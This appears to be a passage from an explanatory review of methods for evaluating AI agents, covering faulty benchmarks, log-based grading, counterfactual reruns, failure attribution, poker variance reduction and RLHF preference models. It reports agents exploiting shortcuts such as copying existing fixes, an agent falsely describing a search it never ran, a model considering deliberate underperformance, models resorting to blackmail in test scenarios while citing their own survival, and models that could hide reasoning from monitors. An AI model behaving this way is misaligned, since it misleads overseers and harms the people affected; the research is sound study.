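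Several research groups have reported cases where final scores were misleading. Some scores were too high because agents that were supposed to fix software bugs found the finished fix in the project's version history, or agents facing hacking challenges found the answers in online write-ups. Other scores were too low because of faults in the tests. On one cybersecurity test, installing some missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, overly narrow limits on numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. A final score can also hide how bad a failure was, since a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project can both get a zero.

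Their own case study covered 13 agents on the airline part of τ-bench. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty: nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Dropping these tasks raised the average share of tasks an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. That implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which were close to impossible as written.

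Some of the increase was inevitable, because Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. The finding depends on the fact that they checked each task by hand. Their task numbers don't match those in *Beyond Task Completion*, so the two groups may have used different releases. Still, if the airline tasks in the earlier test had similar faults, GPT-5 sometimes judged agents against a wrong answer.

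The logs also showed a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between two agents with similar scores. On 13 valid tasks where the simulated customer pressed for something against policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their consistency scores were roughly equal.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks wouldn't make all this reading unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. That seems right given how odd some of the shortcuts have been. They answer the objection that an agent shows ability when it finds an unexpected way to succeed by pointing out that people run benchmarks to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. For example, looking up the finished fix for a bug works only where somebody has already fixed it.

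The researchers have most trouble answering the objection that long logs need automated readers, which also make mistakes. They argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their own results are mixed. Asked to find the faulty tasks, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. People disagreed too. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts differed from the researchers' on nine of them. Automated reading seems accurate enough to guide a person's checks, but not yet to replace them.

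### Checks without a judge

Some questions about a run can be answered from the log without judgement, such as whether the agent opened a certain file or looked at a record it had no permission to see. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) builds an evaluation from such facts. A person reviews a machine-readable list of constraints for each task, covering where the agent must look, which records it may use, and the date after which evidence doesn't count. A program then compares the log with the list, and the same log always gets the same score.

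Flynt gives the example of a question about what an employee called Morgan could have known on March 5. Suppose the agent answers that Morgan could have known a customer was likely to leave, and cites a report dated March 12. Morgan may have had other reasons to think so, but the report didn't exist on March 5. A grader that checks only the answer will accept it anyway.

Each run gets one score for the answer and another for the route, and the overall score is

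(w_a × answer + w_t × route) × (1 − v)²,

where w_a and w_t are weights that add up to 1 and v is the rate at which the agent broke limits on access or time. An agent that breaks them half the time keeps a quarter of its score. On questions about whether something is absent from the records, the route gets a weight of 0.7, since an agent can say "no" correctly without having looked.

Flynt tested the program on 96 questions about a simulated company, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. One question asked whether a certain page existed on the company's internal site. The agent said no, in a fluent answer that described a thorough search, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two language models rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the steps the agent took, for an overall score of 0.191.

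The judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, with no log or reference answer, so their poor results don't show that a judge who reads the log would do as badly. The agent's answer was also false, and an ordinary outcome check against the right answer would have caught it. The same is true of the paper's other two worked examples. Flynt's argument is about right answers reached by an invalid route, and a real example of this would make it stronger.

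The method is still useful wherever a rule can be written down exactly. A program could check the shop's identity rule on every refund with very little computation, and the result wouldn't depend on how confidently the agent wrote. But the program can't detect whether an explanation was misleading or a promise unreasonable. It also checks only what passes through recorded tools, so if a developer pastes the outdated refund policy into the agent's instructions, the log will contain no sign that the agent consulted it.

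### More than one right way

Many step scores compare the agent's route with a reference route, which can penalise an agent for being original. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) includes a version of a training method called StepTool that rewards a step if the agent picks the tool used in the reference run, or one that helps it progress towards that run. The refund agent that took its amounts from the payment system's display could lose marks under this scheme. *TRACE* has a milder form of the problem. It counts an observation as informative only if its text is closer to the reference answer than anything the agent had found before, so a search that rules out a tempting false lead earns no credit.

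This is a good objection to scoring by resemblance, but it is weaker against scoring by rules, because a rule can forbid certain steps and leave the rest open. Flynt specifies limits and required evidence without fixing the order of actions, and the neutral label in *AgentProcessBench* lets an agent explore without penalty. Rules can still be too narrow. If GroundEval's list requires the agent to search a particular folder, an agent that finds the right answer in a better source will lose marks until somebody corrects the list.

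Outcome scoring has the same problem, because a reference result can leave out a legitimate alternative just as a reference route can. The benchmark that would have failed GPT-5 for booking a replacement flight was checking the end state, and its designers had assumed that the only proper result was an unchanged database.

### What written reasoning can show

A step judge can often read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. That reasoning may not accurately explain why the agent acted as it did, but sometimes it is the only evidence available. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose and then answered honestly. Its answers alone would have looked the same as those of a model that had never considered doing so.

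But the reasoning may not match what the agent does. When Kimi told a customer that the 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., its written reasoning gave the correct time, according to Cao and colleagues. A judge who relied on the reasoning would have approved the step, but comparing the message with the flight data exposes the error immediately.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two relevant abilities. A model that can solve problems without writing any reasoning down may leave the decisive part out, and a model that can control what its written reasoning looks like could keep something out of it. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning silently, and some changes of architecture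 also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

They call both abilities imperfect proxies, which is fair, because a model that can hide its reasons may not be doing so. For now, reading the reasoning helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings monitors that read it outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon is a reminder that this can change if developers start training on what the monitor finds.

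How much this matters depends on what the step judge is trying to establish. Without knowing why, a judge can see that Mistral charged $209 when the customer had agreed to $69. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause. The agent's reasoning can suggest one, but the developer still has to check it by changing something and running the agent again.

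## The case for changing one decision and seeing what follows

A decision mattered if a different one would have changed the result, or at least the chances of it. Neither the final score nor a rating of the decision's quality can show whether that is so. A careless step may change nothing, as when the refund agent misspells a name in an internal note, and a run may go wrong at a sensible step, as when a reasonable search happens to return the outdated policy.

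He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, give two examples from agents that search through code. A text search that finds nothing may lead the agent to abandon the right folder, but an analysis that tracks which outputs the agent used would miss this effect, because an empty result leaves no content for later steps to use. Reading a long file, by contrast, can add thousands of tokens to the agent's context without changing any of its later actions.

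An investigator can tell these cases apart by changing the step and rerunning the agent from there. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sums up the position.

### The effect of one action

He and colleagues define the effect of replacing action a with action a′ at step t as

θ_t(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | τ_(t−1)].

Y(a) is the final score if the agent takes action a at step t, τ_(t−1) is the trajectory through the previous step, and E is an average over everything that can still vary afterwards. The history stays fixed, so the agent has the same request, has read the same documents and made the same earlier mistakes. After taking action a, it continues as it usually would.

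For the refund agent, replacing the outdated policy with the current one has an effect of 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50.

If the shop deleted the outdated policy from its files and ran the agent from the start on many new requests, its success rate would rise from 60% to 70%. The gain is only 0.10 because the agent had opened the outdated policy in one run out of five, while 0.50 is how much the mistake lowered the chance of success in the run where it happened. Both numbers are correct. He and colleagues complain that most studies that remove a step and restart the agent measure the average effect across runs but describe it as if it were the effect in the run where the step occurred.

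### Dividing up the result

An investigator who wants to compare all the steps of a run needs a measure that applies to each of them. Let v_t be the agent's success probability just after step t, with v_0 the probability before it has done anything. The contribution of step t is

Δ_t = v_t − v_(t−1).

Sutton's point that such changes add up to the gap between the first prediction and the result follows at once. Every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

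Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T = v_T − v_0 = Y − v_0.

The last equality holds because the result is known once the run is over. The table shows the sum for the failed refund and for a lucky run like run B, where an arithmetic slip made up for the outdated policy.

| Step | Failed run: probability afterwards | Contribution | Lucky run: probability afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |
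| Open the outdated policy | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Look up the order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Compute the amount | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| Issue the refund | 0 | −0.05 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Total | | −0.60 | | +0.40 |

In the failed run, opening the outdated policy accounts for two thirds of the loss, and issuing the refund accounts for a twelfth. The shop paid out the money at the last step, but by then the agent had only a 5% chance of getting the refund right.

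In the lucky run, the arithmetic slip gets the most credit. That correctly identifies what rescued the run, but it would be absurd as a grade for workmanship. Contributions measure influence on the result, so they would miss a skipped identity check, just as labels from sampled completions would.

Opening the outdated policy contributes −0.40, but replacing that action raises the probability of success by 0.50. The two figures differ because a contribution compares the action with what this agent typically does. The agent's average probability of success is 0.60 at the start and falls to 0.20 once it opens the outdated policy. If the agent always opened that policy, its probability of success would be 0.20 from the start, and opening the policy would contribute nothing, although replacing the action would still gain 0.50. Contributions do not reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time,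 so a developer has to try a different action to find it.

Comparing an action with the agent's own average has an older use in training teams of agents. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), Foerster and colleagues introduced a method known as COMA for agents that share a single reward, such as a squad of units in the game StarCraft. COMA trains a critic, Q, to predict the team's return from the situation s and everybody's actions. The credit for agent i is then

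A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i) Q(s, a with a′_i in place of a_i),

where a is the set of actions the team chose, π_i(a′_i) is the probability that agent i would choose a′_i, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. The teammates' actions stay fixed, much as the history does in the refund case. COMA never plays out the alternatives, however. It relies on the critic's predictions for them, so its credit is only as good as the critic.

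### Bad choices and bad luck

A step consists of an action and the response to it, so He and colleagues split the step's contribution into two parts. The first compares the chosen action with the agent's usual choices. The second is the change in the probability of success once the agent sees the response.

Suppose the refund agent always starts by searching for "refund policy", and the shop's search tool returns the outdated version one time in five. Because the agent always makes this search, the action contributes 0 and the tool's response contributes the whole −0.40. The shop should fix the search tool rather than train the agent to choose better actions.

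*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, applies similar reasoning to confirmed failures. The system collects the full trajectory, the tool results, the instructions the agent had and any recent changes to them. A recent change to the instructions might seem to be the cause just because it happened shortly before the failure, so the system replays the case where feasible, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or "unknown", because blaming the wrong cause could lead developers to train the model to work around a broken tool.

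### When a comparison shows a cause

Comparing success rates after two actions doesn't always show the actions' effects, because the agent may have chosen one of them mainly in easy cases. He et al. prove that the comparison gives the causal effect under three assumptions, provided that the agent sometimes takes each action.

The proof relies on the randomness in how language models generate text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Among runs with the same history, only these draws determine which action the agent takes. In effect, actions are assigned at random, as treatments are in a medical trial.

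**The log has to contain everything the agent had in view.** This fails when an agent summarises its history to save space and continues from the summary, as many agents do in long runs. Something missing from the log may then have influenced both the choice and the result, and He and colleagues point out that no reanalysis of the log can recover it. None of their own runs involved such summaries. The assumption also fails in the earlier example of card and bank payments, because the log left out the type of customer.

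The random draws must be independent of the task's difficulty, of chance events in the environment, and of each other. A system that reused the same random seed at every step could violate this, because the draw that picked the action would also affect what came later. An investigator can't test for independence from the logs, so He and colleagues assume it.

**The environment has to be reproducible.** The same action in the same situation must produce the same response. He and colleagues had agents search frozen copies of the code for files relevant to a software problem. They fixed details down to the time zone and the width of the terminal, then ran 100 actions three times each and got identical output every time. Live websites, shared databases and people don't meet this requirement. To replay the headphone refund, the shop would need a copy of its systems as they were that day and a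 customer who gives the same answers again.

The agent's choices also have to vary. He et al. restarted their agent several times from each of ten points in three runs, and its next action varied at only five of those points. In the payment example, recording the customer's type wouldn't have been enough, because the agent always paid one type by card and the other by transfer.

If the agent always takes the same action, the investigator has to insert a different one. It should be an action the agent could plausibly have taken, and the investigator has to actually execute it. Making up the environment's likely response would test the effect of a different observation instead of a different action. The prompt that restarts the agent must also be identical in every arm of the comparison, since the agent may react to it.

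The record of an agent's decisions can include everything the agent took into account, but it may not include any alternatives to the choices the agent made. Medical researchers who study sequences of treatments have the opposite problem. Doctors vary in what they prescribe, so their records do include alternatives, but nobody can be sure that the records contain everything the doctors took into account.

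Even when these assumptions hold, the result is an average over the ways the run might have continued, so it can't establish that this refund would have been correct. The assumptions also don't guarantee that an investigator can measure the effect of a single step with a practical number of replays.

### The decisive step

People who debug agents usually want a simpler answer, the step that ruined the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined that step for teams of agents that take turns, and a lot of later work has adopted their definition. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the credit-assignment survey.) A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action is replaced with a correct one, with earlier actions left unchanged and later ones adjusted "accordingly to ensure correctness". If a run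 contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest is the one that counts.

In the headphone refund, correcting the policy, the computation or the payment alone would have made the run succeed. The lookup contained no mistake. The convention is to choose the earliest mistake, which here is the policy. This gives a single answer for every run and often separates the origin of a failure from its consequences.

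But the earliest decisive mistake isn't always the most damaging. Suppose the agent had first misread "headphones" as "speakers". This lowered its probability of success only from 0.60 to 0.55, because it nearly always notices the error when it looks up the order. If we correct the misreading and assume that every later step goes right, the run succeeds. The misreading then counts as the decisive step, although opening the outdated policy did far more damage.

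*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. The system re-executes the run from the corrected step, with no guarantee that later actions are right. This is closer to the effect θ, but the definition expects a yes or no, while a rerun succeeds only with some probability. After the agent opens the current policy, it still fails three times in ten, so a single rerun could miss the decisive step. A run with two separate fatal mistakes may have no decisive step under this definition, since correcting either one leaves the other in place.

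Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When around their definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that its developers designed by hand. These runs last up to 130 steps.

Three experts identified the decisive steps by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They sometimes had to visit a website to decide whether an agent had missed a fact on it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations, depending on the expert, and discussed those until all three agreed. Their labels are therefore predictions of what a rerun would show, and they made them already knowing how each run had ended.

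Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the same steps. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Giving it the log one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but accuracy was only 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would have scored 11.6%, averaged in the same way. For the longest logs, accuracy in naming the step was near zero however the log was given to the model.

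### Better guesses about reruns

Results had improved a great deal by late 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the output of which earlier ones. It then traces each suspicious event back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another left the film *Demon Slayer* out of its comparison, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the error, because the table at step 12 already contained the missing film.

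Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace how errors spread, and look separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Jin and colleagues use a language model's internal activations instead of asking it for a verdict. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step the experts had chosen.

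| Method | Teams built by algorithm | Magentic-One | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reading step by step, without the right answer (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (half the runs) | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | not separate | not separate | 52.7% |

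Where a paper gives only separate figures, the last column weights them by the number of runs. Small differences in the table mean little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used only 29 Magentic-One runs in each test, so one run changes the result by more than three percentage points. Deng and colleagues also named the responsible agent in 72.3% of all runs. In November, *CoLFA* (2026) reported accuracy gains of 1.8% to 3.3% over the best competing method in each of its tests, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

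None of these figures shows that changing the chosen step would have saved the run, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. In the last stage of their method, "counterfactual verification", a model judges whether a repair would have worked. They chose this over replaying the run because it matches how the experts made the labels. A score of 50% therefore means that a model's guess about a rerun agreed with the experts' guess half the time.

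A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this uncertainty by planting errors in runs. Scores on it are much higher. With the same underlying model, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 planted failures. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other tasks from the benchmark.

Better methods can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks, because the score for simple step-by-step reading also rose, from 27.2% on Who&When to 69.0% on the planted failures in the tests by Deng and colleagues. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The experts may also have mislabelled some of the original runs, in which case a perfect method would score well below 100%. Rerunning the original failures with the labelled steps corrected would help show which explanation is right.

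### Resampling from a single sentence

The experiment is easier to run on a chain of written reasoning. When a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, its only input is the text so far, and there is no outside environment to restore. An investigator can cut the text at any sentence and let the model continue from there.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that a sentence could raise or lower the success rate. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

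For each sentence S, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else, T, at that point. Often T just says the same thing in other words, and then the comparison shows nothing about whether S mattered. So they kept only the continuations where T differed enough in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. The importance of the sentence is

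importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)],

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place and p(A′) is the distribution without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For example, if replacing a sentence lowers the share of right answers from 80% to 20%, and all the wrong answers agree, the divergence is about 0.83. It is also 0.83 if the share rises from 20% to 80%. Unlike a contribution, the measure doesn't distinguish a sentence that saves a solution from one that ruins it, so the researchers also plotted accuracy from sentence to sentence.

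In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The model's chances of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first and then to binary, and its chances jumped.

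An older way to find important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one and force it to answer. That misses sentence 13, because the model had made a plan but hadn't yet done the calculation. Across the 20 solutions, forced answers picked out sentences where the model calculated, while resampling picked out those where it planned, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work. Once the model has settled on a plan, it will probably do the calculations that follow from it. The refund agent's computation likewise followed mostly from its choice of policy.

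Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time (attention is how a model draws on earlier text) and measured how much each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some of the disagreement may arise because blocking attention puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

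The study has other limits, several of them acknowledged in the paper. Resampling gives a low score even to the sentence that introduced an idea if the model would have reached that idea by another route. The researchers didn't formally examine how the model corrects its errors. Ten problems of medium difficulty are also a narrow base for claims about reasoning in general, although the researchers did try their methods on other models.

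A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), compared two ways of changing a chain of reasoning. An investigator can write a new sentence by hand or resample until the model produces a suitable one. Handwritten sentences had smaller and less stable effects on the model's decisions than resampled ones. An investigator who relied on handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that a step hardly matters.

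The same researchers tested whether the reasons a model gives for an action cause it. They used scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail and may mention their own survival in their written reasoning. Resampling showed that the sentences about survival had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, though someone who read only the reasoning could easily have mistaken them for the motive.

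## What win rates and pairwise preferences leave undecided

Resampling a step hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so people who compare systems usually collect ordinary results, often from thousands of games or votes. Averaging over many training runs can recover the effect of a frequent decision, but even a reliable average can be consistent with quite different ways of making decisions. A program may win because it played well or because it was dealt good cards, and a voter may have liked an agent's decisions or only their results. Even an agent with a perfect record may have learned a rule that nobody intended.

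### Eighty thousand hands of poker

In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands over seven days against four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet everything they have. Poker players state a win rate as the number of big blinds won per 100 hands, not the share of hands won. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Claudico lost by over 9 big blinds per 100 hands, whereas strong professionals win by about 5. But Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *AIVAT* that the loss was only on the edge of statistical significance.

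In Burch and colleagues' own no-limit experiments, the winnings from one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If hands against Claudico varied as much, the average over 80,000 hands had a standard error of 13/√80,000, or about 0.046 big blinds per hand. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which is about as large as Claudico's loss.

The organisers had already tried to limit the effect of luck. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that they paired the professionals and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. Both rooms used the same deals, with the program and the human in opposite seats, so a good hand for the program in one room was a good hand for the human in the other. Schmid describes the improvement as modest.

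### Adding back what chance took

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects each hand for luck. Suppose a player makes a bet that wins 100 chips with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. Before the cards decide it, the bet is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips. AIVAT adds the expected value before the chance event and subtracts the value after it:

corrected result = result + value before − value after.

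A win becomes 100 + 20 − 100 = +20, and a loss becomes −100 + 20 + 100 = +20. Either way, the player's score is what the bet was worth.

Nobody knows the exact values in a real game, so AIVAT uses estimates. Suppose an analyst wrongly thinks winning the bet is worth only 50 and losing it costs only 50. The estimated value before the event is then 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10.

| | Win (probability 0.6) | Loss (probability 0.4) | Average |
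|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | +100 | −100 | +20 |
| Corrected with exact values | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Corrected with the wrong estimates | +60 | −40 | +20 |

The wrong estimates remove only half of the spread, but they don't change the average. Burch and colleagues proved that the average stays the same however poor the estimates are, as long as the analyst knows the true probabilities. A player therefore can't gain by adapting its play to the scoring method.

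The same correction works for some of the players' own choices. Good poker requires unpredictability, such as sometimes bluffing with a weak hand. Analysts who have a program's strategy know the probability of each action it might have taken, so they can treat its choice like another card from the deck. They can also average over all the private cards the program might have held, given how it bet. They can't do either for a human opponent, because nobody knows that player's probabilities.

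In no-limit hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation by about 68%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so analysts need only about a tenth as many. The size of the reduction depends on the quality of the estimates. In a much smaller poker game, the standard deviation fell by 99.8% when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, but by only 48% to 75% when one of them called or raised at random.

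Schmid reports how AIVAT reduced the uncertainty in DeepStack's results against 33 professional poker players in late 2016. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack's raw winnings were 49 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 22. The AIVAT estimate was also 49, but give or take 4. DeepStack beat all 11 players who finished their 3,000 hands, and the result was significant for ten of them. Without AIVAT, 3,000 hands would be too few to judge the result against an individual player with much confidence.

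AIVAT is still in use. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands against a very strong poker program. Running the models cost about $5,200, and the same precision without AIVAT would have cost around $52,000. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 3. GPT-4 had lost 136.

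### What remains when the luck is gone

AIVAT gives a more precise estimate of a player's average winnings, but it doesn't by itself identify bad decisions. Each correction subtracts the contribution of one card or one random choice from the score. If a program always makes the same terrible bet with a certain hand, the choice involves no chance, so the hand's expected value is the same before and after the bet. The correction is therefore zero, and the loss shows up only in the average. In the ideal case, with exact values and both strategies known, every hand gets the same corrected score. An analyst then knows precisely how good the player is but can't tell from the scores which hands it played badly.

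In the 2026 results, GPT-4o lost 64.9 big blinds per 100 hands, and a simple program that folded whenever it couldn't check lost 64.6. GPT-4o's figure has a wide margin of 15, but a reader couldn't tell from the two scores that GPT-4o was reasoning about its cards and the program was not.

To find particular mistakes, Provost and colleagues had to examine GPT-5.3's written reasoning. They found that it misread about 2% of its hands, taking cards of different suits for cards of the same suit or the reverse. The mistake usually happened at the start and then affected the rest of the hand.

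Their benchmark also fails to penalize predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat, but will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, just as a random player would. The poker program likewise doesn't adapt to its opponent, so a model loses nothing by being predictable. GPT-5.3 reraised an opening bet only with its best hands and called with nearly everything else, which would let an alert opponent infer how strong its hand was. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably much easier to exploit than their scores suggest.

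*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) improved the models' play by giving them written advice suited to each situation. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7, with margins of error of 2.5 and 2.1, so the improvement is clear. But the advice covered about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand, and the two loss rates don't show which parts of the advice helped.

### Better results or better decisions

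Many tasks have no built-in measure of success like chips in poker. For these tasks, developers often show people two pieces of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function that predicts the answers. Training an agent on rewards learned this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The fitting requires an assumption about what a preference means. The most common one applies the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings, to the total reward in each piece of behaviour:

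P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in two segments of a trajectory. If the sums are equal, the probability that the first segment is preferred is 50%, and if R₁ is one point higher, it is 73%. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature assumes this relationship.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people judge decisions as well as rewards. Their alternative replaces the sum of rewards with regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best available actions:

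regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

V*(s_t) is the expected return from the situation at step t if the agent does the best it can from then on. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the expected return if the agent takes a_t, the action it actually chose, and then does its best. The probability of preferring the first segment is 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)), so people should tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

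Their main example is a vehicle that loses one point for every move until it reaches its goal. In one segment the vehicle makes two moves away from the goal, and in the other it makes two moves towards it. Suppose both segments start five moves from the goal.

| | Moving away | Moving closer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible return from the start | −5 | −5 |
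| Best possible return from the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |

The summed-reward model treats the segments as equal, so it predicts that people's preferences will split evenly. The regret model's prediction, that 98% of people will prefer the vehicle that moves closer, is surely nearer the truth.

The models can also differ when luck is involved. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, the sum of rewards is high, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. Buying it adds to regret whether the ticket wins or loses. Unlike step contributions, regret also reveals a mistake that an agent makes every time, because it compares each action with the best one available.

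When two segments start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task, and no chance is involved, the models make identical predictions, because the vehicle that moved away has to come back and its total then includes the wasted moves. So the ambiguity is worst for fragments of a run and for runs where luck affects the result.

### What people preferred

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people who had learned to play a delivery game. A van moves around a grid of 100 squares, loses points for each move, and gains 50 for reaching its destination or loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

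They measured how well each model predicted these preferences by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. Lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. This means the summed-reward model typically gave the chosen answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret describes the preferences better, but a lot of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained.

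A more direct test compared pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward. People tended to prefer segments that improved the van's prospects, although where the van started and finished shouldn't have mattered if they cared only about reward within the segment.

The choice of model also affected what an agent learned from the answers. With about 180 preferences or more, reward functions fitted under either model always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often, even though the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results.

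Under the summed-reward model, even unlimited preferences can leave the right behaviour undecided. If two segments are equally long, adding two points to the reward for every move raises both totals by the same amount, so the model still predicts the same preferences. But the change turns a penalty of 1 per move into a bonus of 1, so the van should now drive around forever instead of heading for its destination.

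Luck creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. Somebody who consistently prefers larger rewards will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show whether gambling is a good idea. Somebody who judges by regret will prefer the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe option in the second.

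People may not know the best action. Assmus and colleagues raise this objection and propose that voters combine the reward they have seen with a rough guess about how well the agent they are watching will do next. This seems more realistic for complicated tasks, where voters can recognise progress without knowing the best way to do the task.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" That group's answers fitted the summed-reward model better than those of people asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but the change wasn't significant. Each group had only nine people, and those who saw the neutral question may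 already have been judging mostly by regret.

Displaying a number next to each path had a clearer effect. Some participants saw the path's summed reward and others saw its regret. Both groups' answers shifted towards the measure they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. So a developer who wants to know which decisions were good shouldn't rely on a general question about preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions, since a person can sensibly prefer winning the lottery to losing it and still think buying the ticket was a mistake.

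### Mistaking advantage for reward

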